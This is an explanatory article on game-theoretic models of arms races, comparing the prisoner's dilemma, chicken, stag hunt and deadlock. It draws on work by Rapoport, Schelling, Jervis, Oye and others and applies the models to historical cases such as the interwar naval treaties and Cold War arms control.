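# The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival chicken and stag-hunt models

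## Why arming looks like the only rational choice

In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons in response to one another. The best-known example is the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union; another is the battleship-building of Britain, the United States and Japan around 1920. Since the 1950s scholars have often analysed such races with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The standard analysis treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by arming, whatever the rival does. Critics have proposed other games, mainly chicken and the stag hunt, which have the same two choices but rank the results differently, and so lead to different conclusions about what could end a race.

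All of these games address why two states would keep buying weapons that leave both of them poorer and no safer. In *Anatol Rapoport*, an interview with the mathematician, Spencer (1984) described the superpowers as losing both money and safety by racing, with neither willing to disarm alone in case the other attacked. The prisoner's dilemma is appealing mostly because it produces this result without assuming that leaders are foolish or malicious.

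### One table, four games

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to arm or disarm without knowing the other's choice. A state's payoff is a number that ranks the outcome for that state, with higher numbers being better. It gets T (temptation) when it alone is armed, R (reward) when both disarm, P (punishment) when both arm, and S (sucker) when it alone is disarmed. Each cell lists A's payoff first, with example numbers in brackets.

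| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **A arms** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

The rational choice depends on how a state ranks the four letters. Two terms help compare the rankings. A dominant strategy is better for a player whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

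| Game | Ranking | Best reply to a disarmed rival | Best reply to an armed rival | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Arm | Arm | Both arm |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Arm | Disarm | One arms and the other disarms (either way round) |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Disarm | Arm | Both disarm; both arm |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Arm | Arm | Both arm |

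(Chicken and the stag hunt each have one more equilibrium, in which both states choose at random with particular odds.)

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye retells the stories behind the games' names. In chicken, two drivers race at each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, which both consider worse. An arms race is a game of chicken if matching the rival is more dangerous than falling behind. In the stag hunt, a group can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any hunter can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only for fear that someone else is about to. Deadlock has no story because its outcome is not a puzzle. A state would rather both sides were armed than both disarmed, so it arms.

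Oye cites a fellow political scientist, Harrison Wagner, who advises that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain. This complicates the reading of arms races as prisoner's dilemmas, because each side's best replies are the same in both games. An outside observer therefore can't tell from two states' heavy armament whether they regret the race.

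### The prisoner's dilemma, step by step

With the payoffs above, if B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming too and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by disarming and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs and also arms. Each ends up with 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had disarmed.

Mutual arming is a Nash equilibrium because a state that disarmed alone would drop from 1 to 0. Under mutual disarmament, either state could move from 3 to 5 by arming, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. Only the order of the payoffs matters here, not the size of the gaps between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. A would arm even if it were certain that B was peaceful.

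Rapoport argued in his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma* that an agreement only replaces the original problem with a new one, whether to keep the agreement or break it. If B keeps its promise to disarm, A gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. These are the same payoffs A faced when choosing whether to arm without an agreement, so A still does better by breaking its promise whatever B does. In a stag hunt, a promise has a better chance, because a state that expects the other side to keep its word does best by keeping its own.

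Courts enforce promises within a country, but Oye starts from the premise that no authority above states does the same. If one existed and fined any state that armed, a fine above 2 would end the dilemma by making disarming the better choice whether or not the rival armed. A weaker authority that fined only 1.5 would turn the game into chicken without securing disarmament. T would fall to 3.5 and P to −0.5, so each state would still want to be the only one armed, but would prefer to stay disarmed if its rival had already armed.

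### Where the game came from, and what Rapoport did with it

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had hired mathematicians to think about military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds to see whether people would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, then supplied the story for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Two prisoners in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The game's name first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

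Rapoport, then at the University of Michigan, used the game to criticize the nuclear strategists. His *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) both dealt with the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to a 1970 essay on his books in The New York Review of Books, he objected that the strategists treated the rivalry as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. In the table above, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both states disarm and to 2 if both arm, so the race destroys 4 units that neither side captures. A zero-sum analysis cannot represent that loss. Rapoport argued that once the loss is counted, two states that each reason correctly about their own interest can ruin both. *Game Theory and Peace Research* (Simpson, 2018) quotes the conclusion Rapoport and Albert Chammah drew in a 1965 book on the game: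 "the paradox forces a re-examination of our concept of rational decision".

How much this proves is disputed. The New York Review's critic admired Rapoport's politics but thought that the game theory added nothing to them, since he could have argued for coexistence without it. Rapoport's solution, that each side should be trustworthy and trust the other, also has a logical problem. If a government minds breaking its word enough to keep it when cheating would pay, then its true payoff for cheating is below R, and it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Redefining rationality doesn't help a government whose payoffs really are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The argument still supports the narrower point that the result may not be sensible even if each side acted sensibly, and I think most readers would grant that this is worth having.

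Game theory also did not produce the doctrines Rapoport was attacking, though many historians have assumed it did. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, looked for the models that supposedly shaped nuclear strategy and found almost none before the later 1960s, when the strategy was already in place. Even the chicken matrix, which later writers credited to the early strategists, first appeared in Rapoport's own work in 1965. O'Neill reads Rapoport as making the subtler charge that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that pure reasoning could solve nuclear dilemmas.

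### Playing again next year

The usual answer to the dilemma is that states play more than once. Oye notes that states set military budgets repeatedly, with broadly similar options each time, so budgeting is a repeated game, whereas a surprise attack that could be decisive is closer to a single play. Nash saw the importance of repetition very early. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, he observed that if play has no fixed end, it is an equilibrium for each side to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever.

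The condition for this to work takes a few lines. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a state values the next round compared with this one. If both states stay disarmed, each collects R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T once. Its rival then re-arms permanently, and the cheat gets P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

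Restraint is at least as good as cheating when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the illustrative numbers, the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.5, restraint and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14. The threat to re-arm permanently is also believable, because once the rival has re-armed for good, a state can do no better than arm.

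Impatience lowers δ, and Nash also pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as discounting. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, and sees a 0.9 chance that the rivalry continues in its present form, has a δ of 0.81. A more tempting weapon raises the required δ instead. If T were 10, the required δ would be 0.78.

The condition omits S, the payoff for being caught disarmed, because it assumes that the rival is certain to start with restraint. S matters once that is uncertain. Suppose each state chooses between always arming and staying disarmed until the other arms. With δ at 0.9, two restrained states get 30 each, a state that always arms gets 14 against a restrained one, two states that always arm get 10 each, and a restrained state gets 9 against one that always arms. These payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt. Repetition has removed the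 temptation to cheat a reliable partner, but a state still has reason to fear an unreliable one. At this level of patience the fear is small, and restraint does at least as well as arming on average if there is at least a 1 in 17 chance that the rival is restrained too. With δ at 0.6, that chance must be at least 1 in 2.

Permanent re-arming is also a severe penalty. Tit-for-tat is milder: it starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. Rapoport's essay describes how it won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the first with 14 programs and the second with 63. It never outscored an opponent in a direct match, but it won on total points because it drew long runs of cooperation from other programs, while the cleverer entries lowered each other's scores. The milder penalty is a weaker deterrent, though. A state facing tit-for-tat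 can arm and disarm in alternate rounds, collecting 5 and then 0, and this earns more than steady cooperation if δ is below two-thirds. Whether real governments retaliate in kind is an empirical question.

A familiar objection is that if both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the start. Oye replies that governments generally do not know which round is the last, which seems fair for most rivalries. His warning that repetition can make matters worse in chicken is more troubling. A driver may refuse to swerve in one round to build a reputation that forces others to swerve in later ones.

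### What inspection buys

So far cheating has come to light after a single round. Weapons programmes can stay secret for longer. Say the cheat goes undetected for k rounds, collecting T in each, before the rival finds out and re-arms for good. The same algebra then gives:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
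| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A state with a δ of 0.75 would therefore keep a treaty if inspectors could expose a violation within two rounds, but break it if they needed three, even if its intentions and the penalty stayed the same. The simplest argument for inspection is that faster detection makes restraint worthwhile for less patient governments.

Inspection is less clear-cut in practice. Oye observes that the two superpowers had markedly different ideas of what would violate détente, their relaxation of tensions in the 1970s, so even perfect information might not have settled who had defected. Arms suppliers and defence planners also resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint, which makes reciprocity hard to carry out. The algebra also holds only if the game continues after cheating is discovered. If k rounds of secret arming gave the cheater a decisive lead, the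 threat to re-arm would come too late, and no discount factor would sustain the agreement.

### A third armed state

In August 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Officials cited Russian violations. According to *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021), the main strategic target was China, which the treaty did not bind and whose missiles the United States could not match in Asia while it remained a party.

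Zagare models such rivalries as a three-person prisoner's dilemma. Each state that disarms creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war, which all three share equally. That state alone gives up 1 unit by disarming.

| How many of the other two disarm | Payoff from disarming | Payoff from arming |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4/3 |
| One | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Neither | −1/3 | 0 |

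Arming is better by a third of a unit in every row, so all three states arm and get 0, though each would get 1 if all disarmed. A new difficulty is that any two states that make a pact to disarm face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. If A is bound to arm, B and C each get 1/3 by disarming together, instead of 0, but either can raise its own payoff to 2/3 by breaking the pact and arming.

Whether two states gain from a pact depends on r, the ratio of the benefit that one state's disarming creates to what that state gives up. A group of m states out of n gains by disarming on its own only if m is greater than n/r. For two states out of three, r must exceed 1.5. Below that, only a treaty including all three can benefit its members. If r exceeds 3, each state gains by disarming whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma.

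A third state also makes the threat of permanent re-arming less effective. With r at 1.6, Zagare's payoffs imply that two states can sustain restraint with a discount factor of 0.25, while three need about 0.44. With three states, each receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own restraint, so it loses less by arming.

Zagare takes the one hopeful result from the political scientist Norman Schofield. If two states form a pact and can transfer some of their gains, they can persuade the third to join. In the example, the holdout gets 4/3 and the two members get 1/3 each, a total of 2. Universal disarmament would raise the total to 3, so the pair could offer the holdout 5/3 and still have 2/3 each, twice what they had. Getting the pact started is still the hard part, and Zagare thinks it might take an outside shock, or a state so large that it gains from restraint even while others free-ride.

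The naval conferences between the world wars fit this pattern fairly well. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain backed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, with American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan pressed for 10:10:7. It accepted the lower ratio after the other two let it scrap an older, smaller ship instead of the new battleship *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927, the British and Americans could not agree on what parity in cruisers meant, so they had no pact for Japan to join, and the talks failed. They settled the question in 1929, and all three countries reached an agreement in London the next year. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the Washington and London treaties expired two years later.

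## How fear and weapons technology change the game

In the prisoner's dilemma, being armed alone beats mutual disarmament (T > R), and mutual arming beats being disarmed alone (P > S). Reversing either comparison produces a different game. With the payoffs used so far (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), lowering P to −1 gives chicken, and lowering T to 2 gives a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement over which game fits an arms race is therefore about how bad the two governments think mutual arming is, and how much either would gain from being the only one armed.

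### When neither side can afford the crash

O'Neill notes that in 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage game of chicken. In 1971 the political scientist Glenn Snyder reserved chicken for crises and used the prisoner's dilemma for arms races and alliances. In an arms race, another year of mutual arming is wasteful, but falling behind alone may be worse, so P stays above S. In a crisis, mutual defiance can mean war, which is usually worse than backing down. The same two governments can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over their military budgets and in a game of chicken over a blockade.

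In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that making war more damaging encourages restraint, but that once mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes chicken, and each side can exploit the other's wish to avoid that outcome.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, and the rival yields with probability q. Standing firm is worth 5q + P(1 − q) on average, and yielding is worth 3q + (1 − q). The two are equal when q = (1 − P) / (3 − P), which is how often each side yields in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

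| Payoff if neither yields (P) | Chance that each side yields | Chance that neither yields | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.67 |
| −10 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 2.69 |

Making the crash much worse leaves both sides better off on average, because they risk it much less often. That is roughly the hope behind nuclear deterrence. But the calculation assumes that neither side has committed itself. A state that convinces its rival that it can't back down gets 5, while the rival gets 1. Jervis lists some of the tactics this encourages: making commitments, appearing too irrational to weigh the costs, manipulating communications and pretending not to understand the situation. If both sides use these tactics successfully, they crash and each gets P.

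Valuable cooperation can create the same leverage. Jervis's example is Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. They had too much to lose to risk refusing.

### The burglar downstairs

In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how likely the rival is to disarm. Call that chance p. Disarming is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and arming is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Disarming is at least as good when:

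p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a state should disarm if it sees at least a 1 in 3 chance that its rival will too. If S, the payoff for disarming alone, falls to −9, perhaps because a disarmed state could lose its independence, the chance must be at least 5 in 6. Both sides still prefer mutual disarmament, but a state that wrongly expects its rival to disarm now ends up much worse off.

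In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the problem with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into war in the same way.

In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if it alone is attacked. He then added a known chance that each side attacks even when it shouldn't, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war. That chance changes the average payoff from each choice:

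| Chance of an attack that "should not" happen, on each side | Neither chooses to attack | Attack alone | Both choose to attack | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The game changes at a probability of 0.5, the same value the threshold formula gives for his original payoffs. One dangerous player is enough to change the game. If the probability is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the calmer side attacks in self-defence, and its rival, knowing this, attacks too.

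Schelling had expected each side's fear to feed the other's gradually, but in his model neither side chooses to attack below the threshold and both do above it. He could get a gradual spiral by assuming either nervous people, whose chance of shooting rises with their fear, or rational governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that fears attack will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate for an attack that never happened. The higher risk of a mistaken strike makes its rival more fearful, and the rival then accepts weaker evidence too.

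Better warning can also change the game in the other direction. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5, more than peace, so that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If warning systems foil half of all such attacks, and a foiled attack is worth 0, attacking alone is worth only 0.75 on average, and peace is again the best outcome for both. Schelling concluded that a state might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared this to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him.

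This idea of arms control was unusual because it could mean buying equipment instead of scrapping it. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling wrote that thinking on the subject had changed widely in about a year, largely because of the attention to surprise attack. He returned to the danger of haste in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the railways and army reserves of 1914 as an example. Once a country had begun to mobilise, stopping was difficult and could itself be dangerous.

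Schelling later used similar tables to compare American and Soviet attitudes to particular weapons. Treating each weapon separately is useful because the same two governments may be in a stag hunt over one, where reassurance may be enough for both to hold back, and in deadlock over another, where there is nothing to negotiate.

Schelling's own position is disputed. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, argues that he first assumed both superpowers wanted to coexist, but then decided that uncertainty about intentions made their standoff a prisoner's dilemma. In her view, this made it seem normal for even a security-seeking state to want to exploit its rival, which undermined his case for mutual deterrence. The table supports only part of this. Schelling did derive a prisoner's dilemma from fear, but only when the risk of an unprovoked attack was high (0.8), and he kept the stag hunt at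 0.2. Even at 0.8, attacking beats holding back mainly because peace is so unlikely to last. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, asks more broadly how far Schelling relied on game theory at all.

### A railway to Seistan

Governments occasionally write down how they rank the possible outcomes. Jervis reprints part of a British army memo of March 1903 about building railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered three outcomes. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a "considerable defensive advantage" at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building.

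Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build a railway, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own reasoning, Britain would have preferred this outcome to both sides building, since it would have been equally secure and kept its money, so the game was not deadlock. But he did not make clear whether Britain would rather have had the only railway or no railways at all, so his account could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

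Nicholson also called the British line defensive and the Russian line offensive. Russian officials thought the opposite, and when the two empires later divided Persia into spheres of influence, they asked Britain not to build threatening railways in the British sphere. This is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe. Jervis's larger example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its imports in wartime, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

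Jervis thinks states are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint (a higher R), lose less when a rival exploits them (a higher S), gain less from exploiting a rival (a lower T), or suffer more when both defect (a lower P). In the stag-hunt formula, each of these changes means a state needs less confidence that its rival will cooperate before it disarms. His remaining factor is how much of this confidence the state has.

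He puts most weight on S. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. The argument over whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb was partly about how dangerous a temporary Soviet lead would be. Opponents thought the country could safely allow one, while supporters expected catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to the rival's S. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, even though this would make them harder to destroy.

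P is less straightforward, because lowering it too far produces chicken, which calls for the opposite tactics from a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a state should play down what it could gain by cheating and stress how much it values cooperation. A rival playing chicken would take the same message to mean that threats will work. Jervis gives examples of mistakes in both directions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a guilty country could object to the NATO treaty, which ignored the possibility that the Soviet Union was simply afraid. In the 1930s British leaders, who believed that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

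### Four worlds

Jervis then asks when one state's security comes at another's expense. His answer depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Whether an arms race dies out depends partly on the cost of defence and on whether defensive forces can also attack. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's military spending with 60 cents of defence, but its defensive forces could also attack. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the state answers with $60 million, the rival replies with $36 million, and so on. The total approaches $250 million and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each reply is larger than the last and the race never settles. But if the state can spend its $60 million on fixed fortifications, which can't invade, the rival has no military reason to reply.

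This resembles Lewis Richardson's much older model, which the political scientist James Fearon describes as a pair of equations in which states react automatically to each other's arms. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. He separately asks whether, in a crisis, the two sides would do better to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have. If striking first is better, even a peaceful state has a reason to do it.

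Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | A milder security dilemma. Peaceful states can usually feel safe together. Most periods of history fit best here. |
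| **Weapons can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states buy defences, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Europe before 1914 is an awkward example because its leaders misjudged the technology. Prussia's quick victories over Austria and France had persuaded them that attack would win, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable world, and their armies would have rushed to their own trenches. After the war, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and kept a relaxed military posture, while Germany looked for ways to overcome it and succeeded in 1940. Beliefs about weapons therefore seem to matter at least as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis concedes that his theory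 can't easily explain why the powers got through several crises before 1914 without war.

Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is also difficult. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Hitler's foreign minister explained in 1936 that German fortifications would keep France out while Germany dealt with central Europe. Jervis accepts that no clean definition exists, but thinks some cases are clear enough. Russia's broad railway gauge, for instance, hindered any army crossing the border in either direction. He thinks the Washington naval treaty also favoured defence, because Japan's smaller fleet could defend its home waters but not attack far beyond them, and the United States would have struggled to attack Japan without fortified Pacific bases.

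Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on the threat of retaliation. A missile aimed at a city was therefore defensive, since its owner could credibly use it only in reply to an attack. A system that shielded cities was offensive, because it would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation. This was one argument for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Missiles on submarines came closest to the doubly stable world. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines, so either side could build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

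American policy seems to conflict with this reasoning. According to Amadae, by the late 1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, which removed any prisoner's dilemma between them. Yet in 1974 President Nixon ordered plans for selective nuclear strikes, and in 1980 President Carter approved a policy of preparing to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war. Secure weapons make restraint possible, but leaders also have to believe that those weapons are enough. Jervis had recognized that if leaders think limited nuclear strikes are possible, or that having more missiles makes a state look more resolute, they will again want the same forces for protection as they would for aggression.

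### Can a frightened state prove it?

Jervis hoped that peaceful states could recognise each other by the weapons they bought. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied a more deliberate method, the costly signal, which is a gesture that a fearful state is willing to make but a greedy one isn't.

In a simple example, a fearful state has stag-hunt payoffs (R = 5, T = 3) and a greedy one has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3). Each faces an armed rival and currently gets 1. If the rival trusted them and disarmed, the fearful state would get 5 by disarming too, and the greedy state would get 5 by staying armed. Since trust would raise either state's payoff by 4, both would be willing to make a gesture that lowered it by 2, and the rival could not tell them apart. To distinguish them, the gesture must lower the fearful state's payoff by less than 4 and the greedy state's by more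 than 4. Scrapping forces suited to invasion might qualify, because a state with no plans to invade would lose less by giving them up. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe is the kind of gesture Kydd has in mind.

Such gestures are hardest to make in the doubly dangerous world. If the same tanks serve for attack and defence, a fearful state needs them too, and giving them up could leave it open to conquest.

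Fearon raises the more basic objection that arming to deter an attack is costly even when states are certain of each other's motives. Suppose two states each hold territory worth 10. A war would cost each side 3 and give the winner all the territory, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined arms. If both keep few arms, either could profit by secretly building up its arms and attacking. To remove that temptation, each must keep just over 1 unit of arms, at a cost of 1 per unit. Together they spend about 2 units that a reliable promise not to attack would save. Reassurance about motives can't save that money, because each state already knows exactly what the other wants.

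*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes a related criticism, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict without a world government, and that theorists should study how states enforce agreements. Fearon's objection depends on each state being willing to seize the other's territory if it could do so with little loss. Two states that had no such ambition, and were certain of each other's intentions, would need no arms against each other. But Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, so even a government certain of its neighbour's intentions today may want some protection against that neighbour's next government.

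## What surveys, histories and experiments show

Documents as frank as Nicholson's memo on the Seistan railways are rare, and even he left out one outcome. Researchers can usually see only what governments do. This is weak evidence of what governments want, because arming is the best reply to an armed rival in every game but chicken. Researchers have tried to learn more by questioning politicians, reading government files, looking for patterns in military spending and simulating arms races in the laboratory.

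### What the two sides said they wanted

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that both sides liked mutual disarmament best but each believed the other would rather be the only one armed, a situation he called a perceptual dilemma.

Each government ranks the outcomes as in a stag hunt (say R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) but thinks its rival ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore expects the rival to arm whatever happens, and its best reply is to arm too. Both end up with 1 instead of 5. Each also sees the other arming, as it expected, so experience doesn't correct the mistake. Correcting one side's mistake may not be enough. If A learns that B is peaceful, A still has reason to arm as long as it thinks B will arm out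 of fear. In a real prisoner's dilemma, correcting both sides' beliefs about each other would not stop either from arming.

This evidence is weak because politicians on both sides of almost any arms race would say "we want peace and they want superiority." A senator who privately hoped for American superiority had little reason to say so on a questionnaire, and good reason to describe the Soviet Union as aggressive, since that justified the military budget. Public declarations have the same weakness. The Soviet half of the survey is weaker still, because stand-ins could only guess what the leadership in Moscow wanted. Plous's results fit a perceptual dilemma, but two governments in a prisoner's dilemma could have given much the same answers.

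Researchers in Australia later put the question to federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, and army and peace groups. Their respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers than a perceptual dilemma, and many thought both countries were aggressive. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Australians could misread both superpowers just as Americans and Soviets could misread each other.

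Even sincere answers may be a poor guide to what someone would do in office. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online survey experiments, begun in 2019, about a fictional war with Iran that resembles President Truman's dilemma in 1945. Preferences about using nuclear weapons depended heavily on context and the individual, and the researchers caution against assuming that leaders would act predictably. There is also little other survey evidence to compare with Plous's. Kause et al. (2026) mapped the research on what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons and found renewed interest but only some movement away from scattered, one-off studies.

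### Races that did not end in war

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three ways governments have tried restraint: acting alone, tacit bargaining (seeking restraint through one's own conduct and the rival's response) and formal negotiation. Its examples come from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not lead to war.

Two states that go on arming for decades are probably not playing chicken. The remedy depends on which of the other games they are playing. In a stag hunt, one state's restraint may be enough if it convinces the rival that disarming is safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take advantage of a single act of restraint, so each side needs to make its future restraint depend on the other's, by tacit bargaining or by treaty. In deadlock, no remedy works until at least one state's preferences change.

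In the early 1830s, the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, argued that France should take the neutrality of Belgium, which the great powers had agreed at a conference in London, as proof of peaceful intentions. Belgium had a line of fortresses facing France, on the frontier that was closest to Paris and least defended. Palmerston wrote that the agreement removed these fortresses "by one stroke of the pen" as points of attack. He said that Britain had barred itself from using that route, and that the northern powers had given up their natural route for marching on France.

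The reasoning resembles Kydd's costly signal, since a power planning to invade France would have lost more by the agreement than one that was not. But the letter shows only what Palmerston wanted France to conclude. By 1840 Britain and France had begun an arms race, the first on a list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington that Downs and colleagues reprint.

That list has eight races, and the claim that they "did not end in war" depends heavily on when each is taken to have ended. It includes Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912, two years before they went to war, and Japan and the United States from 1916 to 1922. Because the list leaves out races that did lead to war, its cases can illustrate how restraint works but can't show how often it does.

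Downs and colleagues name four kinds of uncertainty that hinder cooperation: governments misrepresent themselves, their intelligence is imperfect, they misinterpret what they see, and they don't fully control their own side. Misinterpretation is especially damaging to tacit bargaining because states communicate only through their conduct. Suppose two states play tit-for-tat with the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and one mistakes a harmless act for arming. It arms in reply, the other arms in the next round, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, and a second mistake could leave both arming permanently, with a payoff of 1 each per round. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, reached its end date in February 2026 and its terms allowed no further extension, so any later restraint has to come from tacit bargaining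 or a new agreement.

A state also cannot be sure of slowing a race by building defences on its own. Suppose its new defences make each enemy weapon 10 per cent less effective. The enemy now pays about 11 per cent more for the same military effect. If it is very sensitive to cost (a price elasticity of −1.5), it buys about 5 per cent fewer weapons. If it is determined to keep the effect (−0.5), it buys about 5 per cent more. Downs and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, either result is possible.

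### The treaty Washington did not want

Downs and colleagues classify each government's preferences separately, so a state with prisoner's dilemma preferences may face one with deadlock preferences. Failed talks between them could look to outsiders like a missed bargain. By May 1955, the superpowers were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, which makes the game deadlock. Evangelista argues that the 1955 talks did not fail for lack of trust or a better bargaining strategy.

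Evangelista uses the case against two theories of how rivals come to cooperate, tit-for-tat and GRIT. In GRIT, a state makes a series of small concessions on its own and invites the rival to match them. The Soviet Union announced a second series of force reductions in May 1956, but such gestures can't produce a bargain that the other government doesn't want. Tit-for-tat treats a state as a single player, while Evangelista stresses domestic pressure to arm and the coalitions behind each side's bargaining position. In December 1954, for example, American officials drew up a paper listing where the State and Defense departments agreed and differed on arms control. On this view, the American payoffs depended partly on which department was winning the argument.

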